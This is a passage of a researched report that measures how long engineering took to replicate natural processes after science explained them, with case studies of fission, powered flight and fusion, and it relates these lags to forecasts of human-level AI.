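# How long engineering has taken to replicate what science already understood, and what this implies for AI forecasts

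## What the question is and how a lag is measured

In December 1938 the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that a uranium nucleus had split in two, according to the American Physical Society's *December 1938*. Four years later, on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago sustained the first fission chain reaction, according to OSTI's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. Physicists understood by 1939 that fusion powers the Sun, but it still supplies no electricity grid, and by September 2026 no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility consumed, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026).

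This report asks how long engineers usually take to replicate what a natural process does once scientists have explained it. The question matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because the brain already does what many AI researchers want machines to do, and nobody has fully explained how. Some forecasters expect machines to match the brain soon after neuroscientists explain it. Others hold that machines cannot match it before then. Either claim could be true without the other. An explanation might be necessary but still leave decades of engineering to do, or it might help engineers without being necessary.

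The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), disputes the idea that explanation has to come first. He imagines an argument in the late 1800s between an optimist, who thinks people will fly soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and a sceptic. The sceptic replies that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to get there. Kokotajlo then applies the same argument to AI. The optimist expects human-level AI within a few years of neural networks that are as large as a human brain and train for as long as a human lifetime, while the sceptic lists features of the brain that the networks lack. Kokotajlo also quotes a writer who associates the demand for more neuroscience with academics trained in neuroscience or cognitive science, who tend to think that developers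 will have to build many of the brain's inborn assumptions into AI by hand.

Kokotajlo's data on engines favour the optimist in the case of flight, but he calls the precedent weak evidence about AI, and a single case could hardly be more than that. Adding cases means measuring them all in the same way, which is harder than it looks.

### The events on the timeline

"Understood" and "replicated" each cover several events, which can lie decades apart.

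- The *principle date* is the year in which researchers published the basic explanation of how a process works and had evidence to support it.
- The *design-theory date* is the year in which theory could supply the numbers that a builder needs, such as how large, how hot or how strong a working device must be.
- *First replication* is the first human-made system that anyone showed to perform the function at all, however badly.
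- *Parity* is the point at which a human-made system equals the natural one on a stated measure.
- *Surpassing* is whatever lies beyond parity on that same measure.
- *Practical use* begins when people rely on the system to do the job outside the laboratory.

These events need not happen in the order listed. Practical use can come long before parity, for instance. Kokotajlo points out that aeroplanes were useful without coming anywhere near the energy efficiency of birds, and without being able to soar or take off from rough ground. The date of parity in flight also depends heavily on whether we measure speed or energy per kilometre, and both measures are valid. So a claim that engineers have "matched" nature is incomplete without a stated measure.

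Practical use is harder to date than the other events and depends less on science. The Roots of Progress newsletter essay *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* treats scientific foundations as only one of the conditions for an invention, and a market as another. A device can therefore go unused for years after engineers have solved the technical problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates the development of a technology from its deployment for a similar reason. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that some take much longer. He thinks people often confuse the time scales without noticing, and that this leads to some badly wrong predictions.

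### The lag and its two dates

The lag is a subtraction:

L = t(replication) − t(understanding)

Here t(understanding) can be the principle date or the design-theory date, and t(replication) can be any of the later events. If a case has both a principle date and a design-theory date, the lag to first replication splits into two parts:

L = [t(design theory) − t(principle)] + [t(first replication) − t(design theory)]

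The left-hand bracket is the time scientists spent turning an explanation into usable numbers, and the right-hand bracket is the time engineers spent building. Two cases with the same total can be divided very differently. The division matters for a forecast because a field that already has its design theory has only the building time left.

Fission shows how far L moves when the dates change. The early dates in the table come from a timeline by Atomic Archive.

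| Clock starts | Clock stops | L |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 1938: Meitner and Frisch interpret Otto Hahn's results | 2 December 1942: first self-sustaining chain reaction | 3.9 years |
| 11 February 1939: they publish the interpretation | 2 December 1942: first self-sustaining chain reaction | 3.8 years |
| 11 February 1939: they publish the interpretation | Mid-1950s: reactors begin to supply a grid | about 15 years |
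| 11 February 1939: they publish the interpretation | 1934: Fermi's group in Rome splits uranium without knowing it | about −5 years |

The choice of end event changes the measured lag a great deal, while starting the clock at the insight rather than at its publication makes almost no difference. Emilio Segrè, a physicist who took part in the 1934 Rome experiments, writes in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) that almost five years passed before Hahn and his colleague Fritz Strassmann realised what the neutrons were doing to the uranium. Fermi believed he had made new elements heavier than uranium, and he received a Nobel Prize for them in the same month that Hahn's results arrived. The definition of first replication excludes 1934 as an end date because nobody had then shown that fission was taking place. That choice is defensible, but someone who accepted 1934 would class fission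 as an invention that came before its explanation.

The table also shows that comparing fission's four years with fusion's eighty-seven is unfair to fusion, because fission's lag ends at an experimental pile while fusion's continues until there is a power station. If both are measured to the first supply of electricity to a grid, fission took about fifteen years. The difference is still large, but a good deal smaller than the usual comparison suggests.

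Medical research has had this problem on a larger scale. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that quantified the delay between health research and its use, and found few that they could compare. Three teams had each arrived at 17 years, which became a commonly cited figure, but they had measured different parts of the process. One followed original research through to its adoption in practice, another traced papers on the care of newborns back through four generations of citations, and the third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. The first team had added up averages from separate studies of separate stages. One of those stages had taken anywhere from 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that allowing for this range raises the total to as much as 23 years.

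A single sample can also give very different lags. One study in the review started from highly cited medical papers and worked back to the first description of each treatment. The middle half of the cases took between 0 and 28 years from first description to first use in humans, and between 0 and 221 years from first description to first *specific* use. An average over so wide a range describes hardly any of the cases. *How long does biomedical research take?*, a study from 2015, repeats the complaint about the three 17s and adds that researchers had paid little attention to where the delay builds up.

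Medicine has ethics boards, trial registers and licensing authorities, which all record dates. The histories of flight and photosynthesis have far fewer such records, so there is no reason to expect more precise lag figures from them than from medicine.

### Copying a mechanism and substituting for it

Engineers can reproduce a natural function by *mechanism copying*, which means building a system that works by the same steps as the natural one, or by *functional substitution*, which means getting the same result by different steps. An ornithopter copies the bird's mechanism by flapping its wings, while a propeller aeroplane flies by a different mechanism. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025), a conference paper on whether AI systems should think like people, takes the aeroplane as its model because engineers achieved flight without copying how birds fly.

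The distinction between copying nature and substituting for it is one of degree. A gliding bird and an aeroplane both stay up because a wing pushes air downwards, so the aeroplane copies the bird's lift, but it replaces the bird's propulsion. Artificial neural networks borrow the idea of many simple connected units from the brain, but as far as Kokotajlo's sceptic can tell, the brain does not use the usual method for training them. Whether they are copies or substitutes depends on how much detail one uses to describe the brain.

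The starting point for measuring a lag depends on whether engineers copy a natural mechanism or build a substitute, because the two require different knowledge. A team that copies a mechanism needs to understand it, while a team that builds a substitute needs to understand only the principles its own machine runs on, which may come from another science. It would be odd to date the aeroplane's lag from the explanation of flapping flight, since aeroplane designers don't have to wait for that explanation. Most of the dispute over forecasts about the brain is about which of these routes AI takes. If AI is a copy, the lag starts when neuroscientists explain the brain, but if it is a substitute, the date of that explanation has no bearing on when the machine arrives.

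### Negative lags and censored cases

When the working device comes before the explanation, L is less than zero. Substitution easily produces such a *negative lag*, and trial and error can too. Negative lags are relevant to the claim that machines cannot do what the brain does until somebody explains the brain. If the claim is meant as a general rule about technology, one sound counterexample refutes it. It could still hold for brains in particular, but its defenders would have to say how brains differ from the counterexample. No single case can settle the separate claim that machines will follow *soon* after an explanation, because that claim is about the distribution of lags.

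Negative lags also make averages misleading. Lags of −40 and +40 years average to zero, which would suggest that the explanation and the machine tend to arrive together, even though they arrived 40 years apart in both cases.

A *censored case* is one in which the end event has not happened yet. The term comes from statistics, where it describes patients who are still alive when a study of survival closes. For a censored case L has no value, only a floor:

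L > t(today) − t(understanding)

Fusion has not yet supplied electricity to the grid, so with 1939 as the principle date, its lag is at least 87 years as of 2026. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to open its first power plant in the early 2030s, according to Scientific American's *Could fusion energy soon join the U.S. power grid?* (2026). If it keeps to that schedule, the lag will be a little over ninety years. The choice of end event matters as much here as it does for fission. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that physicists at the US National Ignition Facility have already produced a fusion reaction that briefly gave out more energy than it took in. If the end event is energy gain in the reaction itself, the lag has already ended.

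Leaving out censored cases, meaning those still unfinished, makes the typical lag look shorter than it is, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished. Entering them at their current age also understates the lag, but by less. The review by Morris and colleagues includes an example of how to record such cases properly. An Australian study followed research projects that received ethical approval between 1979 and 1981, and checked in 1992 which had been published. The range given for the lag is 3.9 to 5.7 years for projects with positive results, and 6.9 years to infinity for those with negative or inconclusive results, presumably because many of the latter had still not been published.

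The start date can be missing too. Kokotajlo cites a history of ornithopters that describes a full aerodynamic theory of flapping as an outstanding problem. If people can't be said to have "understood" bird flight until they have that theory, then the lag for the Wright brothers' 1903 flight is negative, already well over a century, and its final length is still unknown. Few people would define understanding so strictly for birds, but some do for brains.

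### Reference classes and the wider study

A builder estimating how long a bridge will take can work through the plans step by step or look up how long the last thirty similar bridges took. Those thirty bridges are a *reference class*, a set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to a new one to base a forecast on. If twenty of the thirty took more than three years, the builder starts with a two-in-three chance that this one will too, then adjusts for whatever is unusual about it. This method guards against the common habit of imagining a plan going well and forgetting how similar plans have usually gone.

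Its weak point is deciding which cases are similar. Human-level AI could belong with powered flight, where success came quickly once the engines were good enough, with fusion, or with large engineering projects in general, which tend to run late. Each class gives a different forecast, and history alone doesn't show which is right. More cases do help show how much the choice matters. It would matter little if lags were much the same across flight, fusion, photosynthesis and the rest, but if they varied widely, the forecast would depend almost entirely on which cases AI was judged to resemble.

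Kokotajlo wrote in January 2021 that he would like a more thorough investigation of cases in which people try to design something with an obvious biological counterpart, to find out whether flight was typical. If it was, he thought this would be strong evidence that transformative AI is near. He measures the lag from when engines reach the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, whereas L starts at the principle date. He treats that ratio as the *key variable*, the measurable quantity whose growth decides when replication becomes possible. A case can have a short lag after its key variable reaches the required level but a very long one after its principle date, so evidence about L only partly answers his question.

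AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had already begun a related project. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) listed 32 candidate problems that both evolution and engineering have addressed, from jumping to liver function, and proposed to record, among other things, how long engineers took to match evolution's best designs. The group reasoned that the more similar the answers were across problems, the more strongly it should expect AI to follow the same pattern. In November 2026 the project's page still carried a notice that the project had no results.

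AI Impacts did finish one part of the work, a comparison of flying machines with flying animals by Ronny Fernandez and others. *Flights of wonder*, a post from December 2020, announced the last page of that investigation and concluded that "evolution mostly won". The post appeared a month before Kokotajlo's request, so it was not a reply to it, and it compares energy efficiency, not dates. AI Impacts' index for the comparison lists twelve sets of figures, ten for aircraft and one each for the monarch butterfly and the wandering albatross, and none for the other candidate problems. In May 2025, AI Impacts still listed the wider comparison under *Research in progress*. Nobody appears to have published the study that Kokotajlo asked for.

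## Flight: aircraft before a full theory of birds

Kokotajlo's argument rests on powered flight, and the dates in its history are well documented, so it makes a good first case.

### From Cayley to the Wrights

In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley engraved on a silver disc a design for an aircraft with a fixed wing to hold it up and separate paddles to push it forward. Birds use the same wings for both jobs, and most earlier inventors had tried to copy them. Separating lift from thrust meant that a builder could work on each alone. Cayley published the idea in a three-part paper, *On Aerial Navigation*, in 1809 and 1810, so 1810 is a reasonable principle date for fixed-wing flight.

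The lift from a wing grows with the wing's area and with the square of its speed through the air:

lift = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the airspeed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the airflow. Nobody in the nineteenth century could calculate C from first principles, so experimenters had to measure it. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal published influential measurements in an 1889 book on bird flight. He then flew gliders until a crash killed him in 1896.

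Orville and Wilbur Wright began with Lilienthal's figures. They recall in *The Early History of the Airplane* that their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They suspected several errors, including a standard value for wind pressure that they judged at least 20 per cent too high. So they built their own testing machines and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, and made nearly 1,000 glides in it that September and October.

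Control took the Wrights longer. A pilot has to manage an aircraft's pitch (its nose rising or falling), roll (one wing dropping) and yaw (its nose swinging to the side). Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body. The Wrights thought this could never work on a large machine, because the forces that upset an aircraft grow with its wing area while the pilot's weight stays the same. They put a movable surface in front to control pitch and twisted the wings to control roll. In 1901 they found that the wing they had twisted to a steeper angle also met more resistance, so it slowed and sank when it should have risen. A fixed vertical tail made this worse. They solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked with the twist, though their powered machines still sometimes rolled over in turns until September 1905.

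On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four powered flights, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. They designed the wings from their tables, without using a mathematical theory of lift. The German mathematician Martin Kutta had published an early version of such a theory in 1902, and the Russian Nikolai Joukowsky gave the general result in 1906. It states that the lift on each metre of wing equals air density × airspeed × circulation, where circulation measures how far the air's motion around the wing departs from a plain straight flow. The brothers had hoped to find more theory for the propeller, but marine engineers had only rules of thumb for the ship's screw after a century of using it, so the Wrights spent months working out a theory of their own.

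### The power a Flyer needs

In level flight, thrust must equal drag, which is the air's resistance, and the useful power is thrust multiplied by speed. According to The Museum of Flight, the 1903 Flyer weighed 750 pounds (340 kg) with its pilot. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, its propellers gave 90 pounds (400 newtons) of thrust, just enough to fly. Wright and Wright report that the airspeed on the first flight was about 45 feet per second (13.7 metres per second), that the propellers turned 66 per cent of the power they received into useful work, and that the drive chains lost about 5 per cent.

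useful power = 400 N × 13.7 m/s ≈ 5.5 kW

engine power = 5.5 kW ÷ (0.66 × 0.95) ≈ 8.7 kW, or about 11.7 horsepower

According to Hobbs's *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, Orville Wright later calculated from tests of the engine that it had delivered 12.05 horsepower. The close match is partly luck. *Wright Flyer* quotes Orville as giving a design thrust of 90 pounds for a machine of 630 pounds. If drag rose in proportion to weight, the heavier finished aircraft needed 107 pounds of thrust and about 14 horsepower.

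The engine's power-to-weight ratio matters because the engine has to lift its own weight too. Hobbs puts the weight of the 1903 engine at 140 to 180 pounds. At the upper figure, its 12 horsepower works out to about 110 watts per kilogram, and the engine makes up nearly a quarter of the aircraft's weight. An engine with half that ratio would have to weigh 360 pounds to give the same power. The heavier aircraft would then need more power, and so an even heavier engine, and below some ratio no engine, however large, could get the aircraft off the ground.

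However, that minimum depends on the rest of the design, because better wings and propellers can compensate, within limits, for a weaker engine. The Wrights' propellers were about a third more efficient than those of Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley, two better-funded rivals. With a propeller as inefficient as Maxim's or Langley's, the calculation above gives nearly 16 horsepower. When the Wrights first asked manufacturers for a motor, they expected their machine to be lighter and requested only 8 horsepower from a motor of up to 200 pounds, or about 66 watts per kilogram.

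### Kokotajlo's engine data

Kokotajlo began with a hunch that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable for flight, and that aircraft had therefore arrived soon after engines matched bird muscle. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wrights' motor and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the power and weight of historical engines, mostly from before 1910. In the resulting graph, the ratio improves over time and reaches that of bird muscle around the time of the first flights. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that its inventors were the ones they were because of insight and experiment.

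Kokotajlo acknowledges that Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. For many steam engines, the only weight available was that of the whole locomotive, which understates the engine's power per kilogram. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine makes up about half of a locomotive's weight. The line for birds comes from a single species, but he thinks doubling or halving the figure would not change the overall picture much. He also estimates that human muscle at its peak delivers about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. If so, inventors trying to fly by pedalling or flapping had very little chance.

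There is a physical reason to expect something like this result. Flight muscle commonly makes up around a fifth of a bird's weight, not far from the engine's share of the Flyer's weight. If a bird and an aircraft carry a similar fraction of their weight as muscle or engine, and have roughly similar drag for their weight and speed, they will need similar power from each kilogram of muscle or engine.

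The graph is still weak evidence that engines determined when the first airplane flew. A ratio that keeps rising will eventually pass any level, and we have only one crossing to compare with one invention. Kokotajlo made his guess before seeing the engine data, which counts in his favor, but he already knew when the Wrights flew.

Before he had an engine, Wilbur Wright thought the engine problem was already solved. In a lecture in September 1901, he divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balance and steering, and said that only the last was still an obstacle. He added that several builders had already made motors that weighed, according to Hobbs, 9 pounds per horsepower (about 180 watts per kilogram). His main example was an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, which in 1893 had shown enough power to lift itself but failed because its operators could not balance or steer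 it. If Wilbur was right, engines were adequate for up to ten years before anyone flew.

How the Wrights spent their own time also supports this. They had a motor running on the test block six weeks after they started designing it, but the wings and controls had taken them three seasons of gliding. The six weeks are a little misleading, though, because the brothers could draw on years of work by car makers, and nobody had done the equivalent work on control.

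### Langley's better engine

Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, is the best available test of the claim about engines, because he had a far better engine than the Wrights but failed in the same year that they succeeded. On 6 May 1896, his unpiloted Aerodrome No. 5 flew 3,300 feet, the first successful flight by an engine-driven, heavier-than-air craft of substantial size, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Langley then tried to build a version that could carry a person.

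According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly*, Langley hired Stephen Balzer, who had built New York's first home-grown automobile, to make the engine. Balzer's original engine produced 8 horsepower and never ran for more than a few minutes. Langley's assistant Charles Manly rebuilt it as a water-cooled engine that could run for up to ten hours. Google Arts & Culture gives its weight as 2.4 pounds per horsepower, the best ratio of any engine in the world until 1906.

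The two aircraft make an unusually clean comparison, since All-Aero's *Langley Aerodrome A* lists Langley's machine at the same total weight as the Flyer.

| | Langley's Aerodrome A | Wright Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with pilot | 750 lb | 750 lb |
| Engine power | 52 hp | 12 hp |
| Engine power per kilogram | about 670 W | about 110 to 140 W |
| Wingspan | 48 ft | 40 ft |
| Result in 1903 | Fell into the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December | Flew on 17 December |

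Engine weights from this period are not strictly comparable, because some include radiators and other accessories and others do not, but that difference would not account for a five- or sixfold gap.

We would learn little about engines from Langley's failure if it were only bad luck with the launcher. The Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* records that the machine fouled its houseboat launcher on both attempts. All-Aero finds only a small measure of truth in that explanation and calls the aircraft structurally weak and aerodynamically unsound. The National Air and Space Museum's account, which Shu-Aero's *Langley Aerodrome A* reproduces, is similar. Langley concentrated on the engine and simply enlarged his successful models, whose structure, aerodynamics and controls did not suit a full-sized aircraft. The aviation pioneer Glenn Curtiss got the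 Aerodrome into the air in 1914, but only after important changes to its design.

The second explanation is more convincing, and if it is correct, an engine several times better than bird muscle was not sufficient for flight. Kokotajlo could accept this, because he claims only that a bigger engine makes a good design easier to find, not that it makes a bad design work. Two launches hardly count as a search for a good design. He could also point out that two bicycle makers solved control in about five years, which fits his view that people work out the details fairly quickly once the key variable is in place.

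The history supports a weaker claim than his. Sustained flight required a light engine, so it probably wasn't possible until some time in the 1890s. When it came, within the next ten years or so, depended on wings and control. Somebody could have worked on those a generation earlier with gliders, which need no engine. Wilbur Wright attributed the delay to a lack of practice, estimating that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years.

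### What sceptics forecast in 1903

On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first crash, the New York Times published an editorial that called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco", as IFLScience recounts. Its writer supposed that nature might need a thousand years to make a good flyer out of a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand if it started with no wings, and inferred that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later. The writer had used the time evolution takes as a guide to the time designers take, and even assumed that designers would be slower. But evolution keeps only changes that help an animal survive at every step, and it cannot test a wing shape in isolation, as the Wrights did with dozens.

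The astronomer Simon Newcomb had a more serious argument. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so large machines are at a disadvantage. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work and carry "nothing heavier than an insect", and that carrying a person would take some new metal or new force. He returned to the subject on 22 October 1903, in an essay that Today in Science History traces to the magazine The Independent. "We want a great discovery, not a great invention", he wrote there, in text he later reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

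Newcomb's geometry was correct. The Wrights had run into the same law as boys, when they built ever larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that each flew worse than the last. But the law applies only to machines of the same design, as Newcomb conceded, and the Flyer had a different design from the toy. It had 510 square feet of cloth on a light, braced frame, so each square foot had to carry only about a pound and a half. Newcomb's example was a flat plane of 100 square feet, which would need a speed of up to a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. He also asked how a pilot could slow down and land without falling. Glider pilots had been landing for years by then, and in 1900 the Wrights had repeatedly landed at more than 20 miles an hour without injury.

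Newcomb overlooked experiments that others had already done, and he assumed that the missing piece was a discovery in physics. His reputation gave the argument weight even after events had refuted it. *They Wouldn't Believe* names it as one reason Americans dismissed reports of the Wrights' flights.

Being close to the work did not guarantee a good forecast either. In 1901 a dejected Wilbur Wright predicted that powered flight was a thousand years away, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It. He knew as much about the problem as anyone, and he flew a powered aircraft himself about two years later.

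### Machines that flap

Newcomb also had the order backwards. Aircraft that could carry people came first, and controlled flight by an insect-sized machine took another 110 years. Very small flyers work better when they copy the animal's mechanism, and copying a mechanism has taken much longer than using a different one.

Small ornithopters powered by twisted rubber flew in the 1870s, well before anyone could explain the airflow around them. Large ones are difficult to build because a heavy wing has to stop and reverse twice in every beat, which strains the frame and wastes power. In 2010, 107 years after the Wright Flyer, a human-powered ornithopter from the University of Toronto called the Snowbird stayed up for about 20 seconds after being towed into the air. A year later, Festo showed SmartBird, a robot modelled on a herring gull, and AeroVironment showed a robotic hummingbird that could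 hover.

When biologists applied ordinary wing theory to insects, treating each moment of a wingbeat as if the wing were moving steadily, many species appeared to produce too little lift to stay in the air. In 1996 Charles Ellington and colleagues at Cambridge found the source of most of the missing lift by using smoke to reveal the airflow around hawkmoths and around a larger mechanical model of a hawkmoth's wings. During the downstroke the air rolled up into a *leading-edge vortex*, a tube of spinning air that lies along the front of the wing and lowers the pressure above it. A vortex like this soon breaks away from an aeroplane wing at a steep angle, and the wing stalls, but air flowing out towards the tip of the moth's wing helped hold the vortex in place long enough to provide the extra lift.

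Engineers at Harvard achieved controlled flight in 2013 with the RoboBee, a flapping robot that weighed about 80 milligrams and was powered through a wire. In 2019 a heavier version flew without the wire for less than a second, using solar cells under very bright lamps. In January 2025 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a robot weighing less than a gram that hovered for about 1,000 seconds, far longer than earlier machines of its size, but it too was powered through a wire. An insect carries its own fuel and finds its own way. By that standard, insect flight was still a censored case in 2025, mostly because batteries and electronics were too heavy, as engines had been for airplanes in the 1890s.

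### How long the lag was

These dates give very different lags, depending on which pair we use.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | L |
|---|---|---|
| 1810: Cayley finishes publishing the separation of lift from thrust | 1903: the Wrights fly | 93 years |
| 1810: the same | 1896: Langley's unpiloted Aerodrome No. 5 flies | 86 years |
| 1889: Lilienthal publishes his wing measurements | 1903: the Wrights fly | 14 years |
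| Winter of 1901–02: the Wrights complete their wing tables | 1903: the Wrights fly | about 2 years |
| 1906: Joukowsky publishes the general theory of lift | 1903: the Wrights fly | −3 years |
| 1996: Ellington's group describes the leading-edge vortex | 2013: the RoboBee flies on a wire | 17 years |

Flight took 93 years from the principle date to first replication, which is the interval to compare with other cases. If the Wrights' tables count as the design theory, about 91 of those years came before the tables and 2 came after. For most of the 91 years, few people were trying to make such tables, and no engine was light enough for powered flight, so even perfect tables in 1850 would not have made it possible. The 91 years therefore overstate how much work the theory took.

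The Wrights relied on some understanding of flight, so the negative figure doesn't show that engineers can manage without any. They had Cayley's principle, Lilienthal's discovery that curved wings work better than flat ones, and their own measurements. They credited those measurements with making an early solution possible. They needed to know how much lift a given wing would produce, but they didn't need Kutta and Joukowsky's explanation of why.

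## Fusion: the physics known by 1939, the power plant still unbuilt

In fusion, unlike in flight, the theory came well before the machine, and nobody has yet built a power plant.

### From Eddington to the hydrogen bomb

In 1920 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium. The chemist Francis Aston had just found that four hydrogen atoms weigh a little under 1 per cent more than one helium atom. If a star turned that extra mass into energy, it could shine for billions of years. But nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, and the centre of the Sun seemed far too cool to force them together. In quantum mechanics, however, a particle can occasionally pass through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, which physicists call tunnelling. In 1929 Robert Atkinson and Fritz Houtermans calculated that tunnelling would let light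 nuclei fuse inside stars.

In 1934 Mark Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Ernest Rutherford fused nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in a Cambridge laboratory. The physicist Hans Bethe then worked out how fusion powers stars. He and Charles Critchfield described a chain of reactions that starts when two protons (ordinary hydrogen nuclei) combine, and in 1939 he published a cycle in which carbon acts as a catalyst. Bethe thought the carbon cycle powered the Sun, but later work showed that the proton chain supplies nearly all of the Sun's energy. Both processes had been published by 1939, so that year is still a fair principle date.

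First replication is harder to date, because it depends on what we take a star's function to be. If the function is fusing nuclei, the Cambridge group replicated it in 1934, before Bethe explained it, by firing a beam of deuterium at a target. But nearly all the particles in such a beam slow down in collisions before they can fuse, so the apparatus used far more energy than it released, whereas a star releases enough to keep itself going. Engineers first released a large amount of fusion energy on 1 November 1952, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that used a fission explosion to compress and heat its fuel. The controlled version took until December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fired lasers at a fuel capsule and got more fusion energy out than the lasers had delivered.

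| Clock starts | Clock stops | L |
|---|---|---|
| 1939: Bethe publishes the carbon cycle | 1934: the Cambridge group fuses deuterium | −5 years |
| 1939: the same | 1952: the first full-scale hydrogen bomb | 13 years |
| 1939: the same | 2022: NIF gets more fusion energy out than its lasers deliver | 83 years |
| 1920: Eddington proposes fusion in stars | 2022: the same | 102 years |
| 1939: Bethe publishes the carbon cycle | A fusion plant supplies a grid | at least 87 years, unfinished |

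The 83 years from 1939 to the NIF shot are the closest match to flight's 93 years, because the NIF shot achieved controlled fusion and the Wrights' 59-second flight achieved controlled flight, but neither had any practical use. The hydrogen bomb took only 13 years, which suggests that physicists understood the reactions well enough by 1952. But a bomb, unlike a power plant, has to hold its fuel together for only a tiny fraction of a second and doesn't have to be safe for people nearby.

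### What a plasma has to achieve

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a fusion reactor would need from its plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their nuclei. His reasoning stayed secret until 1957. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains it.

Lawson first compared how fast fusion heats a plasma with how fast the plasma radiates energy. When deuterium fuses with tritium, a still heavier and radioactive form of hydrogen, a neutron carries off four-fifths of the energy. The rest goes to a charged helium nucleus, which can stay in the plasma and heat it. Meanwhile, the plasma loses energy as X-rays. Both the heating and the X-ray loss grow with the square of the density, so their ratio doesn't depend on density. The heating exceeds the loss only above a temperature of 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 50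 million °C.

Lawson then considered a plasma heated for a short pulse. He found that the energy gain, Q, depends only on the temperature and on the density multiplied by the length of the pulse. A plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity gets back (Q + 1)/3 units of energy for each unit it puts in, so he wanted Q to be above 2, the point at which the plant breaks even.

Real plasmas also leak heat. Physicists describe the leak by the *energy confinement time*, τ, which is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its stored heat if nothing replaced it. A plasma *ignites* when its own fusion replaces everything it loses. If we ignore the X-rays, that requires

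¼ × n² × ⟨σv⟩ × ε ≥ 3nT/τ

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature, ⟨σv⟩ a measure of how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and ε the energy of each new helium nucleus. Rearranging gives

n × T × τ ≥ 12T² / (⟨σv⟩ × ε)

The left-hand side is the *triple product*. The right-hand side depends only on temperature and is lowest at about 14 keV, where Wurzel and Hsu calculate a value of 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre with X-ray losses included. EUROfusion's *Wendelstein 7-X sets World record for long plasma triple product* (2025) gives 3 × 10²¹ as the threshold for a power plant.

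ITER, the international reactor under construction in southern France, provides a worked example. Its designers expect 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, at 20 keV and with a confinement time of 3.7 seconds:

10²⁰ × 20 × 3.7 = 7.4 × 10²¹

That is about two and a half times the threshold, but the comparison makes ITER look better than it is, because the density and temperature are for the hottest part of the plasma, while the threshold assumes a pure plasma that is equally hot throughout. ITER's goal is a gain of 10, which falls short of ignition.

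### Sixty years of measurements

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles the triple products that experiments have reached. The table gives some of its figures for machines that hold the plasma with magnets. Most of these machines are tokamaks, which have a ring-shaped chamber.

| Year | Machine | Ion temperature (keV) | Triple product | Shortfall from 3 × 10²¹ |
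|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA (not a tokamak) | 0.09 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3 million times |
| 1969 | T-3 | 0.3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 150,000 times |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 125 times |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 25 times |
| 1991 | JET | 18.6 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 5 times |
| 1995 | TFTR | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4 times |

The record doubled about every eleven months from 1969 to 1978, then about every three and a half years until 1995. Even if that slower pace had continued, a tokamak would have reached the threshold by about 2002. None has, and no tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's data has beaten TFTR's figure.

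The triple product is about as good a candidate for a key variable, in Kokotajlo's sense, as any technology offers. Theory set its threshold decades before machines could approach it, and researchers measured the triple product through most of its rise. A forecast from the trend would still have been wrong by decades, because the trend could continue only if somebody built the next machine.

The triple product also has limits as a measure. More density can make up for less confinement time, but neither can make up for the wrong temperature. In 2018 MagLIF, a device at Sandia National Laboratories, reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹, which would be close to breakeven in a hot tokamak, but its plasma was at only 2.6 keV. Part of TFTR's record, by contrast, comes from running hotter than a reactor needs to. JET achieved a better energy gain in 1997 with a lower triple product.

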